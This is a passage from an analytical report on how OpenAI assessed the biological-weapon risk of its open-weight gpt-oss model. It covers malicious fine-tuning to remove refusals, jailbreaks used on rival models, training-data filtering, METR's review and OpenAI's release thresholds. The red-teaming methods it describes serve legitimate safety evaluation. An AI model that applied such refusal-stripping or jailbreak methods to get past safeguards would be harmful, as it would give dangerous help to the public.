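The comparison with other open-weight models makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than a like-for-like comparison would. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the others, and on the internal tests they gave web browsing to gpt-oss but not to the three other models. The other models also refused some of the written questions about biological threats, and the researchers had to use jailbreaks to get answers, which may have lowered those models' scores further. An attacker could improve those models too, so when an unmodified one matched the retrained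 gpt-oss, that was good evidence that gpt-oss added little on that test.

The estimate of how capable gpt-oss could become is probably too low. The researchers had fairly limited and incomplete training data, and gave the model only basic tools. They also note that many harmful capabilities depend on factual knowledge, which a model mostly acquires during its initial training, and they did not try extending that stage. Having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve the scores, but other simple methods might.

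The estimate will also become outdated, because someone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can retrain it with any method invented since. The gap between the retrained model and High would need to be large enough to allow for several years of such improvements. The study gives little idea of the gap's size, since nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly where High begins.

Another limitation of the comparison with o3 is that OpenAI doesn't give the public the helpful-only version, which the researchers used as an upper bound on what attackers could extract from the public one. That gpt-oss scored below helpful-only o3 is relevant to whether it reached High, but it doesn't show that attackers already had a more capable model.

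### Whether filtering the training data helps

OpenAI also filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity content, out of gpt-oss's training data and reduced several biology-related collections by about half. If this kept some dangerous knowledge out of the model, an attacker would have to put it back, which should be harder than removing refusals.

Wallace and colleagues found no visible benefit from halving the biology data used to train gpt-oss. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities for which OpenAI had not reduced the biology data in the same way. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology.

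This is weak evidence about filtering in general. The two models differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect. The comparison also concerns halving ordinary biology data rather than removing hazardous material. Halving may be too mild, since a model will probably still learn a fact that appears in hundreds of documents even if half of them are removed.

The researchers suggested that giving gpt-oss more biology data might not help attackers much, at least not quickly. But they also listed as a limitation of their study the possibility that restoring the filtered documents would make the model more capable. Both could be true, because the material that OpenAI removed as hazardous may matter much more than additional general biology data.

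O'Brien and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *Deep Ignorance* and got a more encouraging result. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to compare models that had seen dangerous biological material with models whose training data had been filtered to remove it. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected only by training after the initial stage, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

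The two studies don't really conflict. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a narrow body of knowledge and controlled for other differences between their models, while Wallace and colleagues compared two finished models after a broad but partial removal. gpt-oss-120b also has about 17 times as many parameters as the models O'Brien and colleagues used, and a larger model might reconstruct more of what it had not seen.

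*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence against that last worry. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Their models were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues that far.

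Filtering has a more basic weakness against the attacker OpenAI had in mind. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation, for example through a search tool. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web, and browsing was one of the main sources of the retrained model's gains. Filtering should therefore offer more protection when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find online. On the present evidence, filtering seems worth doing but not enough to make a dangerous open-weight model safe.

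### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, an outside expert, to review the method before the release. The reviewers saw an early draft with preliminary results for o4-mini, along with details of the training data that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI wanted recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

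METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It says OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight, including five of the six urgent ones. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers. The most obvious gap was in testing, where METR counted only two of its six suggestions for extra tests as implemented.

The review seems to have improved the study. OpenAI corrected a version of the published-protocol test that had overstated models' performance, trained gpt-oss more directly on the skill that test measured, and added the test on unpublished protocols. The last two changes gave gpt-oss a better chance of looking dangerous, which made its continued failure to match experts on troubleshooting more informative.

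The urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Pre-registration means fixing the criteria before seeing the results so that nobody can change them afterwards, and it reassures outsiders only if they can check that this happened.

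OpenAI disclosed one cut-off, the experts' 80th-percentile score of 36.4% on the unpublished protocols. It did not explain how many such cut-offs a model must pass, or what happens when test results conflict. This matters a lot here because, as METR points out, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four earlier biology tests, all except the published-protocol test. A reviewer suggested dropping that test from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI reasonably kept it on the grounds that nothing else provided the same information. That test was not the only obstacle, since o3 also missed the cut-off on the new test of unpublished protocols. But falling short on published protocols can't be decisive, because ChatGPT Agent did so too and OpenAI had treated it as High less than three weeks earlier.

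METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve what METR published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to a confidential draft from its discussion of the criteria for High. METR says its conclusions did not change, and the published review is openly critical about those criteria.

### Later open-weight releases

OpenAI has released other open-weight models since, but none that raises the same question. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models in October, both retrained from gpt-oss to sort content according to a policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) compares them with the original models on basic safety tests. The worst-case estimate for gpt-oss should largely apply to them too, because attackers could already retrain the originals, and teaching a model to label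 content is unlikely to teach it much biology.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal data. As The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* explains, the model labels text instead of generating it. It is therefore unlikely to give laboratory advice.

OpenAI lists nine releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026 and describes none of them as open-weight. So it appears that gpt-oss-120b is still the most capable model whose weights OpenAI has released in recent years, and that the company has not yet had to use malicious fine-tuning to assess a more capable model for open-weight release.

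The next decision about an open-weight release would probably be much harder. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that by September open-weight models ranked fifth to eighth on a general index of AI capability, behind four closed models. Whatever gpt-oss added in August 2025 presumably matters less now, but a new model would have to be far more capable than gpt-oss to compete with them. Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High. They thought safe releases would then require new methods, such as ways to stop people from retraining a model for particular tasks, and broader investment in society's defences against biological threats.

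## Does OpenAI apply one standard to closed and open-weight models?

OpenAI's stated policy is to judge both kinds of release against the same capability threshold, a position it took well before gpt-oss. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) responded to a request for views on open weights from the US telecommunications agency NTIA. It argued that developers of highly capable models should assess catastrophic risk before release, whether they plan to publish the weights or offer access through an API. It said testing of open-weight models should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

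The Preparedness Framework takes the same approach. It lists releasing weights among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date, so a model that passed as a closed product may need a new assessment before anyone can download it. Under the framework, testers should also account for the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

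A model below High capability doesn't need High safeguards, whether its weights are open or closed. At High, the same rules would affect closed and open-weight releases very differently. The framework lists three kinds of argument that malicious users won't cause severe harm: the model resists their requests, monitoring catches them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these works for a model that anyone can download and retrain. High also requires strong security for the weights, which makes little sense if OpenAI publishes them. The framework therefore comes close to ruling out an open-weight release at High, although OpenAI doesn't state this as a rule.

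OpenAI has a stronger incentive to avoid a High rating for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because it would probably have to cancel the open-weight release. With a closed model, a High rating means OpenAI has to do extra work and block some legitimate questions.

### Two decisions 19 days apart

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025 and gpt-oss on 5 August. Both were close to o3 in biology, but OpenAI put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

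| | ChatGPT Agent | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Helpful-only | Retrained to remove refusals and improve at biology |
| Compared with o3 | Similar, but better at combining many sources | Behind on most internal tests, similar on SecureBio's |
| Decision | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| Protection after release | Refusals, monitoring, bans and repairs | Refusals that users can train away |

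The best argument that OpenAI's decisions are consistent is that they fit the models' relative capabilities. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some of o3's successors to reach it, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). ChatGPT Agent was a successor with better search, while gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3 even after OpenAI had tried to make it dangerous. A threshold just above o3 would therefore separate ChatGPT Agent from gpt-oss.

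The best argument that OpenAI applies different standards is that it seems to have handled its doubts about ChatGPT Agent and gpt-oss differently. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High because it could not rule out that a few small gains had taken the model over the threshold. A retrained gpt-oss that roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests was presumably near the threshold too, and other people can keep improving it for years.

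In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman argues that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so developers need to add a safety buffer to account for better methods of drawing those abilities out. He notes that the 2025 framework mentions no such buffer. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework does refer to "appropriate safety margins", but it doesn't specify their size or whether open-weight models need larger ones.

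An invented example shows why open-weight releases should require more confidence that a model is below High. Suppose OpenAI is 90% confident that a model is below High. If it releases the model as a closed product with safeguards that would stop 90% of serious misuse, the remaining risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of the risk from a model that is certainly High and has no safeguards. If it publishes the weights, the remaining risk is 10%. To reduce that to 1%, OpenAI would need to be 99% confident that the model was below High.

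Even o3 had early versions of OpenAI's biology safeguards, but people who download gpt-oss get a model of roughly similar biological ability with no monitoring.

The two ratings are therefore compatible, but the same threshold did not protect the public equally against a mistaken rating in both cases. OpenAI hasn't published how confident it was that gpt-oss was below High, so outsiders can't tell whether it demanded more certainty than it did for closed models.

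### Which baseline counts

The 2021 baseline for High leaves out rivals' models, but for gpt-oss OpenAI also considered how much the model added to what existing models could do. Wallace and colleagues say they gave this comparison more weight than in previous OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

Being unable to fix a mistake is usually a reason for more caution, but OpenAI presumably reasoned that if it can't reduce the risk later, it should compare the world with the release to the world without it. That comparison is worth making, but it could have made the standard either stricter or looser. If gpt-oss had to be below High and also add little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, OpenAI applied a test that it doesn't apply to closed models. If the small marginal risk instead reassured OpenAI about a model uncomfortably close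 to High, the standard was looser.

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reports favourable answers to both questions but does not explain what it would have done if the answers had conflicted. Such a conflict is quite likely with a future model. As open-weight models improve, a new one could add almost nothing to the capabilities already available and still be High relative to 2021. The framework would then require safeguards that an open-weight model can't have, while the comparison with existing open-weight models would make the release look harmless.

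### How small steps add up

Marginal comparisons also don't account for small increases that add up over several releases. If the best open-weight model scores 15 points below the High threshold and each new release, from any developer, adds three points, the fifth release will reach the threshold. Each developer can truthfully report that its model added only three points, but together they will have made a High model available to everyone.

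Developers might not notice the individual gains. OpenAI's test of unpublished protocols has a margin of error of about 12 points, and on a test that imprecise, a three-point gain would be indistinguishable from noise. Every developer in the series could therefore report no detectable increase in risk.

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any clear jump, so they write that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI used much the same reasoning when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High.

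For gpt-oss, OpenAI's finding that the model was still below High in absolute terms protected against this problem. A fixed threshold is the right kind of protection, but it works only if developers can measure accurately near it, and it restrains only those who have adopted one. In the example, a fifth developer that looked only at marginal risk would release its model. Comparing each release with the same older model, as well as with the latest one, would help. Developers would then report gains of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 points, and the trend would be obvious well before the fifth release.

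### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The Preparedness Framework also covers the possibility that another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI points out that this could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires, but only if:

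- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Stein-Perlman thinks the clause is good, partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But he doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, and the vague safeguard standards he criticises elsewhere would make it hard to check whether it had.

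In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz argues that the clause creates good incentives if everyone can agree on what counts as dangerous. He worries that OpenAI could easily use it as an excuse, especially if the rival's model is well behind its own. He wants OpenAI to name the rival and explain what the rival did wrong. He would also require OpenAI's model to be no more capable than the rival's and to have all of the rival's protections and more, with a trusted third party checking both.

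His proposals would matter most if the rival's model were open-weight. Almost any closed model with working monitoring is more protective than a model whose safeguards users can remove, so OpenAI could weaken its protections a great deal and still meet the third condition. The first condition would then have to be the main limit on OpenAI, and it is a marginal-risk test that small steps can gradually erode. The wording also doesn't rule out using the clause to release the weights of a High model, though OpenAI would have to show that its weights were somehow better protected than the rival's.

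OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss, which it had rated below High, and there is no sign that it has used the clause since. It would have had to announce any use, which is stronger evidence than its July 2026 description of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as its most robust yet. That description is the company's own and doesn't rule out weaker protection in one area.

The Frontier Governance Framework contains no equivalent clause. It covers harm on a smaller scale than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people. It contains little about open weights. OpenAI writes that its protections take account of how it releases and distributes a model, but the framework's security measures for weights are for unreleased models. The framework covers only models that meet certain legal definitions, which depend partly on computing power, so a small open-weight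 model might fall outside it.

OpenAI also commits in that document to update its report on a model covered by EU law if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. It could tighten a closed model's safeguards at the same time, but for an open-weight model it might be able to offer little more than a new report and a public warning.

These rules may change soon. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, and it has since rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

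### What closed-model safeguards still achieve

If an attacker can get the same help from an open-weight model, OpenAI's safeguards may only lead them to use that model instead. How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are at biology, and public evidence of that is limited.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Published jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

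CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore show that the model's protections are weaker, but provide little evidence of how much it could help someone make a weapon. CAISI also tested the model with its trained refusals in place, though an attacker could remove them.

The comparison of general ability is more worrying but less direct. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, whose reasoning model OpenAI had already treated as High. If biological ability rises with general ability, GLM-5.2 may well have passed the level at which OpenAI began adding High safeguards to its own models. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

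But models with similar scores on science questions can still differ greatly in practical ability. When CAISI asked the models to build working attacks on software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. There may or may not be a similar gap in laboratory troubleshooting. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) also assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, but those results don't help much here.

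Even if open-weight models are nearly as good, the safeguards on closed models probably still prevent some harm. Suppose 100 people with harmful intentions try a closed model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If 60 of those 90 find an open-weight model that is just as useful, the safeguards still keep 30 people from getting help. The people who switch are likely to be more determined and technically skilled, so the safeguards could reduce risk by less than 30%.

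AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues for this kind of friction. It says that only a few hundred people have trained at the top virology programmes, and that the risk would rise by orders of magnitude if hundreds of millions could get the same skills from a chatbot. It therefore recommends filters for the public and fuller access for people with a genuine need. That estimate assumes chatbots can pass on the skills of a trained virologist, which the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt. But the case for friction doesn't depend on such a large increase in risk, because many would-be attackers may be neither skilled nor persistent, and some will give up if the first product they try refuses.

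Closed models also let developers see what attackers are doing. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

Nobody knows how many attackers would switch to an open-weight model, or how much worse its help would be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies systematic descriptions of potential attackers as a neglected part of misuse testing. Better descriptions would help answer these questions, because a lone novice and an organised group with a machine-learning specialist would respond very differently to a closed model's refusal.

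### What open weights offer in return

Open weights also have benefits. OpenAI's 2024 comment mentions academic research on how models work internally, running models on one's own devices and adapting them to new purposes. A hospital or laboratory that can't send confidential data to an outside company might have few other options. When gpt-oss came out, Altman told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI wanted to get AI to as many people as possible and enable new kinds of research.

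Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them to fend off the cyberattack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Defence against a biological attack depends much more on laboratories, manufacturing and public health services, but the case illustrates why defenders might want models they can run and adapt without another company's permission.

These benefits give OpenAI good reason to release models that are clearly below the High threshold. The case for release is much harder to judge near that threshold, because the Preparedness Framework provides no method for weighing the benefits against a small chance of mass casualties.

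In 2024, OpenAI also wanted to protect smaller developers. It proposed risk assessments for models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and argued that cheaper ones should be exempt because they were much less likely to be dangerous, even after fine-tuning. That exemption now looks hard to defend. Developers can build on expensive research done elsewhere, so a model's training cost is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. By the earlier estimate, the final training run for gpt-oss-120b cost about $4 million (Altman put the research behind the model in the billions), yet OpenAI rightly thought the model needed careful testing.

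### Preparing for models that OpenAI doesn't control

OpenAI responds to the spread of dangerous capabilities by restricting its own strongest models and helping society defend itself. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI argued that if a model posed severe risks, reducing the risk of an open-weight release might depend on making the outside world more resilient. It suggested better screening of synthetic DNA orders and better detection of outbreaks, and said a developer could offer a model through a restricted API first to give defenders time to prepare. In June 2025, OpenAI called again for screening and detection, and acknowledged that not every organisation would take the same precautions with its models.

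OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) turns this into a broader plan. The company expects biological capabilities to keep spreading, and wants trusted defenders to have strong tools before less responsible people can use similar ones for harm. It plans to expand trusted access, support faster development of vaccines and treatments, and improve early warning, diagnosis and emergency planning. It also wants to measure how AI affects both the risk and the defences. Some of the planned measures, such as cleaner indoor air and better respiratory protection, don't depend on identifying a particular pathogen.

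These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, and many would also help against natural outbreaks. But vaccine factories and national warning systems can take years to build, while OpenAI released gpt-oss less than four months after o3. Many of the measures also depend on governments, and the plan sets no deadlines or budgets. It does not discuss open weights, and neither it nor the 2024 comment specifies how strong society's defences would have to be before OpenAI would release the weights of a High model.
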